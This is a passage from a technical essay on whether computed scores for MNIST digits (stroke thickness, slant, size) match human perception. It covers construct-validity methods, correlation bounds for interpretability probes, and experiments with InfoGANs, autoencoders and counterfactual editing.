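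The thickness score ignores direction, so a horizontal stroke 3 pixels wide gets the same score as a vertical one, although it looks 0.08 to 0.16 pixels thicker. The score should therefore slightly underestimate how thick digits with long horizontal strokes, such as 7s, look compared with 1s. If a third of a 7's centre line is horizontal, its average thickness is off by only 1% or 2%. Even for a purely horizontal stroke, the bias is smaller than the quarter-pixel error that can remain after enlarging the image. This seems unlikely to affect a probe on MNIST, where thickness varies so much.

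The illusion could be stronger in written characters. De Waard and colleagues report that vertical and horizontal strokes differ in thickness by 13% and 20% in Futura and Avenir, typefaces whose strokes are meant to look even. If readers need all of that correction, the bias for a 3-pixel stroke is about half a pixel, which would matter. But Arabic typefaces often have thicker horizontal strokes even when the designer wants an even look, so the effect may depend on the script people are used to.

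In principle, a score could correct for this by giving horizontal parts of the centre line more weight. But the experiments covered only horizontal and vertical lines, and much of a handwritten digit is curved or sloping, so any weights for those parts would be guesses.

### Slant: the small 7

The disagreement over slant is easiest to see in a tiny 7. In (column, row) coordinates, its top bar runs from (0,0) to (4,0), and its stem consists of the pixels (3,1), (3,2), (2,3) and (2,4).

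```
# # # # #
. . . # .
. . . # .
. . # . .
. . # . .
```

The stem leans forward. On its own, its S12 is −2 and its S22 is 5, so the moment formula gives arctan(2/5), or about 22° forward. With the bar included, S12 is 0.78 and S22 is 18.9, and the score becomes about 2° backward. The bar's centre is in column 2 and the stem's average column is 2.5, so the ink as a whole shifts slightly to the right down the page. The principal axis gives a worse result, 6° backward.

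A person would most likely answer about 22° forward. Work on handwriting recognition treats slant similarly. *Text Normalization Method for Arabic Handwritten Script*, for example, defines it by how far the vertical strokes of the text lean relative to the baseline, which would exclude the bar of a 7.

Experiments on perceived orientation give some indirect support. Cohen, Singh and Maloney (2008), in *Perceptual segmentation and the perceived orientation of dot clusters*, showed five observers a large elliptical cloud of dots with a small round cloud beside it. When the clouds were close together, the observers' judgments of orientation followed the principal axis of all the dots. As the gap widened, their judgments approached the axis of the large cloud alone. Cohen and colleagues also describe earlier work on solid shapes, in which people largely ignored a small part that joined a larger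 one at sharp corners.

The bar of a 7 also meets the stem at a sharp corner, so people may discount it in the same way. But in those experiments people discounted the smaller part, and the bar of this 7 has more pixels than the stem. If readers still judge the 7 by its stem, they presumably do so because they know how people write a 7.

Lee and colleagues' participants also estimated the tilt of single lines. Their typical error works out to roughly 16° on a 180° scale, so one person's estimate of a digit's slant is a coarse measurement. They were best at noticing small differences in tilt near the vertical and the horizontal, which suggests that they could easily tell a leaning stem from an upright one. When the area of the mark also varied, their estimates of tilt were barely better than random guesses. The marks in that task were filled squares, so participants may have had no main direction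 to go by. People may likewise have no firm opinion about the slant of a round 0.

The bar makes it hard to compare the slant of a 7 with that of a 1. Even two 7s can get different scores for the same lean if one has a shorter bar:

| Bar of the 7 | S12 | S22 | Slant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pixels (columns 0–4) | 0.8 | 18.9 | 2° backward |
| Four pixels (columns 1–4) | −2.0 | 17.5 | 7° forward |
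| Three pixels (columns 2–4) | −4.1 | 15.7 | 15° forward |

Subtracting the average score of all 7s from each 7's score would remove the typical effect of the bar but leave the differences in this table, which come from the bar's length and not from how much the handwriting slants.

The score is much more reliable for changes to a single digit. If a program shears the whole 7 forward by 0.2 pixels per row, the tangent of the score rises by exactly 0.2, and the score goes from 2° backward to 9° forward. The score always puts sheared copies of the same digit in the right order.

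### Thick for an 8

People who label images often answer yes or no when asked whether a digit is thick. To turn a thickness score into such a label, the researcher needs a cut-off. *Vagueness and Grammar* (Kennedy, 2007) explains why the word "thick" doesn't supply one. On this account, an adjective such as "tall" or "thick" assigns each object a degree on a scale. "This is thick" is true if the degree reaches a standard, and the standard depends on the context, often on a comparison class the speaker has in mind. A thickness score can stand in for the scale, but it doesn't provide the standard needed to set the cut-off.

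Suppose a labeller judges each digit's thickness against others of its own class. A stroke of 2.9 pixels may well be thick for an 8, because heavy strokes soon fill its two small loops. A 1 has no loops to fill, so 3.1 pixels may be ordinary. The labeller is then consistent in marking the 8 as thick and the 1 as not thick. No single cut-off can reproduce both labels, because any value low enough to include the 8 also includes the 1.

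Giving each class its own cut-off would solve this, but only if the labellers compared 8s with 8s. A labeller who has seen a whole page in the same hand may mean "thick for this writer", and could then call a 3.1-pixel stroke thin if the writer always uses a marker pen. A question such as "Is this digit thick?" lets each labeller choose what to compare the digit with. The researcher can specify the comparison in the question, or ask which of two digits is thicker, which needs no cut-off.

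"Slanted" seems to work differently. Kennedy separates adjectives like "tall" from adjectives like "bent", for which any noticeable amount is enough. One thin stroke can be thicker than another without being thick, but a rod that is more bent than another must be bent. Likewise, a digit that is more slanted than another is slanted, so the cut-off should be close to zero for every class. But a score of zero doesn't always mean upright. With a cut-off of 5° in either direction, the small 7 counts as upright despite its leaning stem, while the earlier 7 with a vertical stem, which scored about 30° backward, counts as strongly slanted.

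### When the physical quantity is the target

An experimenter may reply that human perception is irrelevant, because a network receives pixel values and there is no particular reason for it to share people's bias towards horizontal lines or their habit of judging circles by diameter. Width in pixels is the right target for testing whether a layer encodes stroke width, and correcting it for an illusion would only add error. Human judgements also don't provide a single fixed target, since the exponent for circles rose from 0.76 to 1.03 when the question changed from "size" to "area".

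This is a good reply if the experimenter reports the result under the quantity's own name. "This layer encodes mean stroke width in pixels" can be true however the digits look to people, but "this layer encodes how thick a digit looks" needs evidence from people. For the small 7, 2° backward is a correct value for the shear of the ink, and is misleading only if it is called "slant". A probe for "size" likewise needs a more exact name, such as height, width, enclosed area or amount of ink.

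## How to test whether a score can replace human labels

Psychologists try to measure things like anxiety and intelligence that no instrument can measure directly, so since at least the 1950s they have worked on how to show that a measurement captures the concept it is named after. They call the degree to which it does so construct validity.

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, hold that researchers have to investigate construct validity whenever they have no fully adequate standard to compare a test with. Suppose scores on test X correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Researchers can use X to predict sweating without interpreting the score, but they need more evidence to claim that X measures proneness to anxiety, because it might measure academic ambition instead. If X also correlates with other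 people's ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, ambition becomes an unlikely explanation.

Human labels may be no more valid than the thickness score they are used to check. Cronbach and Meehl warn of this problem in psychological testing. In their example, a psychiatrist rates a patient as rigid partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter, which may be no better a sign of rigidity than the test itself. A labeller who marks a digit as thick may have reacted to its size or darkness. If the score and the labeller disagree, we need further evidence to tell which is wrong.

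A measure can also become more reliable than the human judgement that first gave us reason to trust it. People first had reason to trust the thermometer because it rose when things felt hotter. It then gave more consistent results than touch, for instance when measuring melting points, and now we use it to correct our sense of heat. We could similarly use a thickness score to correct people's judgements of a stroke's width in pixels, but not of how thick it looks.

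### Reliability, agreement and separation

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these ideas to computed measures. They distinguish reliability from seven aspects of validity, which range from whether the scores look plausible to the consequences of using them. Three checks matter most for thickness.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible. Running a formula twice on the same image doesn't test reliability, because the score can't change. A better test is to move the threshold from 50% to 45% of the brightness range, or enlarge the image by a different method, and measure how much the thickness scores change.

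In *The Proxy Presumption*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) recommend small changes of this kind as the first test in their Construct Validity Protocol, a checklist for scores computed from text. They measure agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one version consistently gives higher values than another. They cite a rule of thumb that an ICC of 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent. They tried eight versions of a score for gratitude in short texts and got an ICC of 0.85.

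The second check is convergent validity, which means agreement with other measures of the same concept. The methods should be as different as possible, which for thickness means comparing the score with people's ratings. Ink area divided by skeleton length is a poor second measure because it uses the same threshold and skeleton as the score, so a broken stroke could distort both. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with poorly validated measures gives a false sense of security. Two scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending would probably agree if both counted arrests, even though arrests are not the same as crimes.

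Separation from measures of other concepts, or discriminant validity, is the check that researchers most often skip. A thickness score should correlate with size only as far as thickness and size really go together. To test this, Campbell and Fiske measure at least two concepts by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. An invented set for digits might look like this:

| Pair of measures | Correlation |
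|---|---|
| Thickness formula and thickness ratings | 0.80 |
| Size formula and size ratings | 0.60 |
| Thickness formula and size formula | 0.30 |
| Thickness ratings and size ratings | 0.65 |
| Thickness formula and size ratings | 0.45 |
| Size formula and thickness ratings | 0.25 |

The thickness formula does well because its agreement with the thickness ratings is the highest in the table. The size formula is more doubtful because the size ratings agree less with it (0.60) than with the same people's thickness ratings (0.65). The raters may have let bold strokes influence both answers. Collecting only thickness ratings would not have revealed this.

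Human ratings can fail this test badly. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of different traits correlated with one another at 0.63 to 0.78, but ratings of each trait correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The word test was itself unreliable, which explains part of the gap, but the children seem to have rated mostly whether they liked someone.

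Li and colleagues also test a score with regression. For thickness, the researcher would predict the score from digit class, height, width and slant, and then check whether adding the score to those properties improves the prediction of human ratings. In the gratitude example, features that describe a text's topic accounted for 78% of the score's variance, but adding the score still improved the prediction of human labels from 0.966 to 0.983, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A large overlap with other properties is therefore a reason to examine a score further, but isn't enough by itself to reject it.

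Such checks are rare, at least in research on language. Li and colleagues reviewed 17 influential papers from 2020 to 2025 that proposed scores for abstract social concepts. By their count, one paper established agreement with an independent measure and none fully demonstrated separation. They mention coding by independent raters as future work, so the exact counts might change, but those raters would probably also find that none of the papers fully demonstrated separation.

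### One name, several programs

Before comparing a score with human labels, it helps to check that different groups compute the same number under the same name. Medical researchers learned this from radiomics, in which they compute hundreds of scores for shape, brightness and texture from scans. In *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, Zwanenburg, Vallières and colleagues (2020) had 25 research teams compute 174 such scores with their own software.

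The first test image was artificial and had only 80 voxels (three-dimensional pixels), and the teams applied no preprocessing. The first round covered 302 scores, counting different settings separately. For 232 of them (77%), fewer than three teams submitted the most common value. That figure overstates the disagreement, because not every team computed every score. But for 147 of the 302, no value had a majority even among the teams that submitted a value. In a second test, on a CT scan of a lung tumour with prescribed preprocessing, fewer than three teams submitted the most common value for 703 of 1,075 scores (65%).

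The causes were mundane differences in how programs interpolated between pixels, represented the tumour's outline or named quantities. For example, two programs may both report "kurtosis", a measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are, but one of them may calculate excess kurtosis, which is always 3 lower.

The teams compared results about every four weeks and corrected their code. By March 2019, two and a half years after the first round, the number of scores with fewer than three matches had fallen to 2 of 487 on the artificial image and 19 of 1,347 on the scan. The teams standardized 169 of the original 174 scores. The five failures included scores based on the smallest tilted box around a tumour, which is a reason for caution about measuring a leaning digit the same way.

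In a second paper titled *The Image Biomarker Standardization Initiative*, Whybra, Zwanenburg and Andrearczyk (2024) report that 458 of 486 scores from filtered images were reproducible across nine teams. But *Radiomics and the Image Biomarker Standardisation Initiative (IBSI)*, a review from October 2025, still lists software as one reason values differ on identical data.

Digit scores have fewer users and simpler formulas, but the same thing can happen to them. *LeapFactual* describes thickness as the average distance from the skeleton to the nearest border, which is half the score that Castro and colleagues define. Its experiments used the official code, so its numbers should be right, but a new program written from the description would give half the thickness.

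A probe's R² would not reveal the mistake, because a linear probe can halve its weights. For five digits with thicknesses of 1 to 5 pixels, the correct and the halved scores correlate perfectly, but their ICC is only 0.48. The mistake would matter if someone applied a cut-off of, say, 3 pixels. Other differences, such as skipping the enlargement, can change the digits' ranking as well as their scores.

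### What imperfect agreement costs

If a probe's output correlates r = 0.9 with a thickness score, and the score correlates ρ = 0.8 with human labels, the probe's output could still correlate much less strongly with the human labels than either number.

To see why, rescale the probe's output p, the score s and the human label h so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then split p and h into a part that follows the score and a remainder:

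p = r·s + e

h = ρ·s + f

The remainders e and f are uncorrelated with s, and their variances are 1 − r² and 1 − ρ². Multiplying the two lines and averaging over the images gives

correlation of p and h = rρ + covariance of e and f

A covariance can't be larger, in either direction, than the product of the two standard deviations. The correlation between the probe and the labels therefore lies within

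rρ ± √((1 − r²)(1 − ρ²))

For r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.8 this is 0.72 ± 0.26, or 0.46 to 0.98.

| Probe and score (r) | Score and labels (ρ) | Lowest possible | If remainders are unrelated | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

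These are correlations, so r = 0.9 corresponds to an R² of about 0.81. The probe is certain to correlate positively with the labels only when r² and ρ² add up to more than 1.

The interval is wide because a correlation of 0.8 between the score and the labels leaves 36% of the variance in the labels unexplained by the score, and a correlation of 0.9 between the probe and the score leaves 19% of the probe's variance unexplained. These correlations don't determine how the two unexplained parts relate to each other. If people treat dark strokes as thick and the probe also picks up darkness, the probe may match people better than the score does. If the probe rates dark strokes as thinner than they are, its correlation with the labels will fall below 0.72. The ends of the interval require a perfect positive or negative correlation between the unexplained parts, which is unlikely in practice, but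 a result near the middle is still an assumption that needs checking.

Li and colleagues also point out that a correlation of ρ = 0.7 with human labels can come entirely from a confounder. They give the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with people only because both flag African American English.

The source of the score's errors matters as much as their size. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025), which applies Jacobs and Wallach's framework to language models that grade text, distinguishes random errors, which reduce reliability, from systematic errors, which reduce validity. For digits, the most worrying systematic errors are those that vary with the digit's class.

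Suppose a slant score equals the lean people see plus an error, and that both vary with a standard deviation of 10°. The images are half 1s and half 7s, and the lean is the same on average for both. In one version of the score the error is random. In the other it is +10° for every 1 and −10° for every 7, much as the bar of a 7 drags its score backward. Either way the score correlates 0.71 with the perceived lean, so a validation study that reported only ρ would rate the two versions as equally good. Three probes show the difference:

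| What the probe reads from the layer | R², random error | R², error by class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the lean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only the class | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 |

When the score's error is random, the best a probe can do is predict the lean, and using the class doesn't help. When the error depends on the class, a probe that uses only the class and carries no information about lean gets the same R² as one that predicts lean perfectly. A network trained to recognise digits almost certainly encodes the class, so the fitted probe will tend to use it too. That probe reaches an R² of 1 but correlates only 0.71 with the lean people see. More images would help with random error but not with class error.

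### The nearest comparisons with people

Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of these scores with people's ratings of individual digits, so ρ is unknown for thickness, size and slant on MNIST. The 0.8 above is only an illustration.

The closest evidence concerns the slant of whole handwritten pages. *Slant Removal Technique for Historical Document Images* used a collection of 190 pages of modern handwriting by 47 writers. Two researchers each took ten slant measurements per page, and the paper reports a standard deviation of 2.45, presumably in degrees, for the human estimates. On pages written with a normal slant, three programs differed from these estimates by about 7° to 8° (root mean square). A standard deviation and a root-mean-square error aren't strictly comparable, but the programs seem to have differed from the people more than the people differed from each other.

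Slant is probably harder to estimate for single digits. *Slant in handwriting recognition* (Schomaker, 1996) notes that estimates for isolated letters are often unreliable, because a letter offers few usable points. It also summarises an experiment by Maarse and Thomassen (1983), in which the slant that readers indicated matched the angle of the pen's path near the middle of the downstrokes. This supports the idea that people judge a 7 by its stem. It also suggests using the average angle of the skeleton along the near-vertical strokes as an alternative to the moment formula. A validation study could test this measure on the same ratings.

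De Zeeuw (2006), in *Slant Correction using Histograms*, gives two reasons for not asking people to judge slant: it can vary even within a word, so no exact right answer exists, and having a person judge the results would take too long. The second reason is weak for single digits, since judging one takes a few seconds.

### A small validation study

A study of thickness could use 400 digits. A random sample from MNIST would contain mostly strokes of medium thickness, so it is better to divide each of the ten classes into five bands by thickness score and draw eight images from each band. This ensures that every class includes thin and thick examples. It also inflates the overall correlation, because extreme cases are easy to agree on, so the researcher should reweight the images to match their natural frequencies before reporting ρ. If the score will later be used on network-generated digits,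 the sample should include some of those too.

Raters could then see two digits side by side and answer "Which has the thicker strokes?" Comparing pairs avoids the problem that one person's 7 out of 10 is another's 5. If each image appears in ten pairs, there are 2,000 pairs. Five raters judging every pair would make 10,000 judgements, which would take a little over eight hours in total at three seconds each. Most pairs should have similar scores, since everyone will get a 1.5-pixel stroke against a 5-pixel one right. The set should include both same-class and mixed-class pairs.

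The Bradley–Terry model turns the answers into one value per image. It finds values a and b such that the probability of choosing the first image is

1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

so a difference of 1 means that people choose the thicker-looking digit 73% of the time.

For slant, raters can match an angle directly. *The effect of Forced Slant on Automatic Writer Identification Performance* (Van Batenburg, 2007) describes Maarse and Thomassen's method, in which the rater has 25 transparent sheets of parallel lines, at steps of 3.6°, and lays them over the writing until one matches the downstrokes. On a screen, the rater could rotate a line instead, with a button for "no clear slant", which raters would often need for 0s.

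How high should the agreement be? A sensible benchmark is how well people agree with each other. Suppose each rater scores every image and two raters typically correlate 0.70. If their errors are independent, the average of k raters has a reliability of

0.7k / (1 + 0.7(k − 1))

and even a perfect score can't correlate with that average by more than the square root of its reliability.

| Raters averaged | Reliability | Highest possible correlation with a score |
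|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A score that correlates 0.70 with single raters is therefore about as good as one more person. A score that correlates 0.80 with them is better, and dividing by 0.84 gives an estimated correlation of 0.96 with the average of a very large group. With r = 0.9 and ρ = 0.96, the probe's correlation with that group average lies between 0.73 and 0.99, instead of the 0.46 to 0.98 calculated earlier. A researcher who ignores the noise in human labels will mistake it for error in the formula. But the correction only removes errors that differ from rater to rater. If all the raters confuse size with thickness, they will agree with each other and the correction will not remove the confusion.

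The researcher should also compute the agreement between scores and human ratings within each digit. For example, suppose three 1s have thickness scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 pixels and ratings of 2, 1 and 2 out of 10, while three 8s have scores of 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 and ratings of 7, 6 and 7. The correlation is 0.93 over all six images because the score separates the 1s from the 8s, but it is zero within each digit. With 40 images per class, the estimates are rough (an observed correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval of about 0.65 to 0.89). That is enough images to spot a class where the score fails, but not to rank the classes.

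If the study will use yes-or-no labels, the researcher has to repeat the comparison after applying the cut-off, because a score that correlates fairly well with human ratings can still produce many wrong labels. When score and rating follow a joint normal distribution and each is cut at its median, a correlation of 0.8 gives the same label for 80% of the images, and 0.9 gives 86%. Percentage agreement is misleading when a label is rare. If people call one digit in ten thick, a formula that labels every digit "not thick" will match their labels 90% of the time. The researcher therefore has to count false positives and false negatives separately, for each class, on images not used to choose the cut-off.

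The researcher can also run the probe on the same 400 images and correlate its output directly with the ratings, provided the probe's training set did not include those images. This gives a measured correlation in place of the wide interval, but only for that network and layer.

Validating a score against human ratings is worth the effort when the score will then replace human raters for many networks or for thousands of newly generated digits. For one concept and one network, a researcher who has collected 400 ratings may as well train the probe on them and drop the formula, since De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that about 250 labelled images were nearly enough to train a probe.

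## What experiments with computed scores have found

Castro and colleagues published the digit scores in 2019, along with the first experiments that used them. The most informative experiments studied generators, which are networks that produce new images. A researcher can set a generator's inputs and measure the digit it produces, so the scores can show how each input affects the digit.

### Matching a generator's codes to the scores

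Castro and colleagues trained three InfoGANs, a type of generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator turns random numbers into images, and a second network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. An InfoGAN gives the generator a few extra inputs, called codes, and trains a recognition network to recover the codes from the image, so the generator has to use them in ways that visibly change the digit. Nobody specifies what each code should control, and before 2019 researchers mostly found out by looking at the images.

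To find out by measurement, Castro and colleagues ran the recognition network on MNIST test digits and compared its code values with the scores. An ordinary correlation can mislead here, because a code may correlate with thickness only through another code. They used the partial correlation instead. This is the correlation that remains after subtracting, from both the score and the code, whatever a linear regression on the other codes can predict. With two codes, the partial correlation between the score and code 1 is

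(r₁ − r₂·r₁₂) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²))

where r₁ and r₂ are the score's correlations with codes 1 and 2, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the codes. Suppose thickness correlates 0.6 with code 1 and 0.8 with code 2, and the codes correlate 0.75 with each other. The partial correlation is then 0 for code 1, because 0.8 × 0.75 already gives 0.6, and 0.66 for code 2.

With more codes, the same quantity comes from the precision matrix P, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the score and all the codes. If the score has the first row and column, and code i has row and column i + 1, then

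partial correlation with code i = −P₁,ᵢ₊₁ / √(P₁,₁ · Pᵢ₊₁,ᵢ₊₁)

A code can be related to thickness and still have a partial correlation near zero. When two codes carry almost the same information, each adds little to the other, so both can have small partial correlations. A high partial correlation can also overstate how much of the variance in thickness a code accounts for. If thickness were exactly the sum of two unrelated codes that vary equally, both would have a partial correlation of 1, although each would account for only half the variance.

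The mutual information gap catches this last case. It compares the two codes that say most about a score:

gap = (I₁ − I₂) / H

I₁ is the information that the best code provides about the score, I₂ is the information from the second-best code, and H is the score's entropy, the amount of information needed to determine it completely. For example, sorting digits into four equally common bands of thickness gives an entropy of 2 bits. If the best code provides 1.5 bits and the second-best 0.3, the gap is (1.5 − 0.3)/2 = 0.6. The gap is 0 if thickness is the sum of two equal codes, but also if no code carries any information about thickness, so having both I₁ and I₂ helps to distinguish these cases.

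The three models differed in their codes and their training digits:

| Model | Codes | Training digits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One ten-way, two continuous | Plain MNIST | Slant mostly in one code, thickness spread over several |
| B | One ten-way, three continuous | Plain, thinned and thickened | Separate codes for thickness and slant |
| C | One ten-way, two continuous, two yes-or-no | Plain, swollen and fractured | No code for swellings or fractures |

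In model A, one setting of the ten-way code correlated with narrow digits and short strokes because it represented the digit 1. The scores made it possible to find the setting for 1s without class labels. A code can therefore correlate with width merely because it selects a digit class.

Model B separated thickness from slant, as Castro and colleagues had expected. A program had thinned or thickened its training digits at random, so thickness was largely independent of the other properties. But model B also had one more continuous code than model A, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra code or the random changes in thickness produced the separation. The separation was also incomplete, since the ten-way code captured part of the slant.

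The thickness code in model B also varied with height. Thickening a digit makes it taller too, so this isn't really a fault in the network. The network learned a change that affects both properties, and we call it "thickness" because the thickness score fits it best. Someone looking at the images might just as reasonably call it "boldness" or even "size".

Castro and colleagues added the two yes-or-no codes to model C, hoping that one would come to mark swellings and the other fractures, but neither did. The average gap over all the properties was only 0.0507, meaning that the best code for a property led the runner-up by about 5% of the information needed to determine that property. The extra codes may even have made the ten-way code worse, since it separated the digits less clearly than in the other two models.

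In a separate experiment, a convolutional network trained with labels distinguished damaged digits from normal ones with 97.5% accuracy, so the damage was detectable. Model C's training, however, did not specifically favor reserving a code for damage. None of the five scores measures swelling or fractures, so Castro and colleagues had to use the editing program's record of which digits it had damaged.

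All these findings come from single training runs with untuned settings. Castro and colleagues warn that a second run of the same set-up could arrange its codes differently. The experiments show that the method can detect separated and mixed codes, but they provide little evidence about InfoGANs in general.

### Measuring what a model draws

So far the experiments had used the recognition network only to get codes from existing digits, and fixed labels would also have worked for those. But a newly generated digit has no recorded labels, so researchers have to measure it.

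Castro and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis in the other direction. They drew 1,000 random settings of the codes, generated a digit from each, and measured the digits. The partial correlations were almost identical to the recognition network's, and the gaps agreed too. The code that tracked slant in the recognition network also changed the slant of the generated digits.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation on existing images. The researchers chose the codes at random, so if a score consistently changes with a code, the code affects that score. This doesn't show how the code changes the digit. The slant score of a 7 depends on the length of its bar as well as the lean of its stem, so a code that only shortened the bar would look like a slant code in both directions. Castro and colleagues also inspected rows of digits drawn with gradually changing codes, which would probably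 reveal this problem.

The scores can also show whether a generator covers the full range of handwriting. Castro and colleagues took 10,000 digits from each of three generators and compared the joint distribution of each set's scores with that of real test digits. Their test statistic is close to zero when the two distributions match.

| Generator | Random inputs | Difference from real digits (×10⁻³) | Standard error | p-value |
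|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 64 | 0.79 | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| GAN | 64 | 1.46 | 1.65 | 0.19 |
| GAN | 2 | 8.88 | 1.81 | below 0.0001 |

The GAN with only two inputs clearly failed to reproduce the variety of real digits, and its scores clustered in a few regions. The other two passed, but their standard errors are larger than the differences, so the test could have missed a moderate mismatch. Passing also shows only that the digits vary realistically in these five properties, so a generator that gave every 4 the same odd corner could pass.

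In another experiment, Castro and colleagues used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers, here ten, and reconstructs the image from them. They trained it only on digits with strokes thinner than 3 pixels, then gave it digits of every thickness to test whether a large reconstruction error would identify a digit outside the training range.

An autoencoder trained on thin digits was fairly good at detecting digits outside its training range. Given one digit from inside the range and one from outside, its reconstruction error was larger for the one outside 85% of the time (an AUC of 0.85). The uncertainty of a digit classifier trained on the same thin digits was higher for the one outside only 67% of the time. The autoencoder may have done better partly because thick digits have more bright pixels to reconstruct, which can increase the error.

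The thickness scores of the reconstructions are more informative, because they show that thick digits consistently came out thinner than they went in, as if the autoencoder had pulled them towards its training range. A recorded thickness could not have shown this, because it describes only the input digit. But a stroke with faded edges also measures as thinner, so researchers should look at the reconstructions before claiming that the network redraws thick digits as clean, thin ones.

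### Using the scores to judge edited digits

More recent work uses the same measurements to judge edits. *LeapFactual* (October 2025) changes a digit until a classifier assigns it to a chosen class, while trying to preserve the handwriting style. It first encodes the digit as 32 numbers. A second network then changes these numbers in small steps, each removing some information about the old class and adding some about the new one. The basic version might stop at a digit that only just changes the classifier's answer, so a variant adds steps that only add information about the new class, to produce a more typical example of it.

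The evaluation compares both versions with two older approaches. One searches for an edit by following the classifier's gradient, and the other uses a generator that takes the class as an input. Each error below is the average difference between the edited digit's score and the score of the encoder's reconstruction of the original, as a percentage of the original's score. "Area" is the area of the box around the digit.

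| Measure | Gradient search | Class-conditioned generator | Basic version | Version with extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that reached the chosen class | 82.8% | 94.2% | 98.7% | 99.1% |
| Error in thickness | 17.2% | 8.6% | 8.1% | 9.0% |
| Error in height | 6.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.0% |
| Error in length | 24.7% | 30.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Error in width | 29.1% | 30.7% | 20.6% | 27.8% |
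| Error in area | 24.8% | 25.6% | 16.7% | 23.0% |
| Error in slant | 437% | 346% | 250% | 331% |

The thickness result is the easiest to interpret. A writer's pen doesn't change between a 3 and an 8, so an edit that changes the digit but preserves style should not change the thickness. An 8.1% error on a 3-pixel stroke is about a quarter of a pixel, which few people would notice. But the class-conditioned generator does nearly as well on thickness, so most of the basic version's advantage is in the other scores.

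Width and length depend partly on the digit's class. A 1 has to get wider to become a normal-looking 0, so the ideal error for these scores is above zero, but nobody has worked out what it should be. *LeapFactual* describes the extra steps as improving correctness without compromising similarity, but they raise the width error from 20.6% to 27.8%. The increase could come from damage to the style or from drawing a more typical digit of the new class.

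Dividing by slants close to zero inflates the slant errors, and the moment formula can add further error because the bar of a 7 affects its score. If an edit turns a 1 leaning 22° forward into a 7 whose stem leans by the same amount, a reader would say the slant hasn't changed. But with a bar like that of the small 7 discussed earlier, the score goes from 22° forward to 2° backward, an error of about 110%.

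Other researchers use the scores to construct data with a known relationship between properties. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025), also a study of image editing, changes the thickness, slant and brightness of MNIST digits with the code that Castro and colleagues released. For about 80% of the digits, the digit d determines the slant:

slant = −27 + 6d + random noise with a standard deviation of 3

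The unit is presumably degrees, so a 0 leans about 27° backward and a 9 about 27° forward. The remaining images have slants taken from ordinary MNIST, so every digit occurs with the full range of slants. If all ten digits are equally common, the digit accounts for 97% of the variance in slant among the images that follow the rule. These images are useful for checking whether an editing method respects a known dependence, but a probe for slant could succeed on them by detecting little more than the digit class.

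### Regression concept vectors

Graziani and colleagues wanted to know both whether a probe can decode a concept from a network and whether the concept affects the network's decision. They trained a tumour detector on more than 40,000 small patches of tissue, and it reached about 92% accuracy.

They based the concepts on the criteria that pathologists use to grade breast cancer, which include how much the cell nuclei vary in size, shape and texture. They computed six measures on 300 breast-tissue patches from another dataset, in which people had already outlined the nuclei.

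| Measure, averaged over the nuclei in a patch | What it describes |
|---|---|
| Area | Size of the outlined nucleus |
| Eccentricity | Elongation of the ellipse with the same second-order moments |
| Euler coefficient | Number of connected pieces minus number of holes |
| Angular second moment | Uniformity of the texture |
| Contrast | Difference in brightness between neighbouring pixels |
| Correlation | How well a pixel's brightness predicts its neighbour's |

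A linear probe was then fitted for each measure by least squares, giving one concept vector per measure and layer. All the measures except eccentricity and the Euler coefficient were already decodable in early layers.

The paper doesn't mention a separate set of test patches. Some layers of this network produce tens of thousands of activations per patch, more than enough to fit any measure perfectly on 300 patches. Scoring such a fit on the same patches would give an R² of 1 for every measure, but the R² for the Euler coefficient is near zero, so the fit was probably restricted or tested on held-out patches in some way.

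The Euler coefficient may also have failed for reasons that have little to do with the network. An outlined nucleus normally has one piece and no holes, which gives a coefficient of 1. If the average coefficient hardly varies from patch to patch, R² will be low for the same reason as with the height of MNIST digits.

To measure a concept's influence, Graziani and colleagues calculate how fast the network's tumour probability f changes as the activations z move along the concept vector v. This is a directional derivative:

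sensitivity = (∂f/∂z) · v

In the earlier two-unit example, the concept vector was (2, −1). If the probability of "tumour" rises by 0.03 per unit of the first activation and by 0.01 per unit of the second, the sensitivity is 2 × 0.03 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.05. This is positive, so more of the concept makes "tumour" more likely, at least for a small step from that patch.

An older method called TCAV summarises the sensitivities by counting how many are positive. A score of 0.5 is what we would expect from a random direction. But TCAV ignores how large the sensitivities are and how well the vector fits its concept. Graziani and colleagues take both into account in their Br score:

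Br = R² × (mean sensitivity / standard deviation of the sensitivities)

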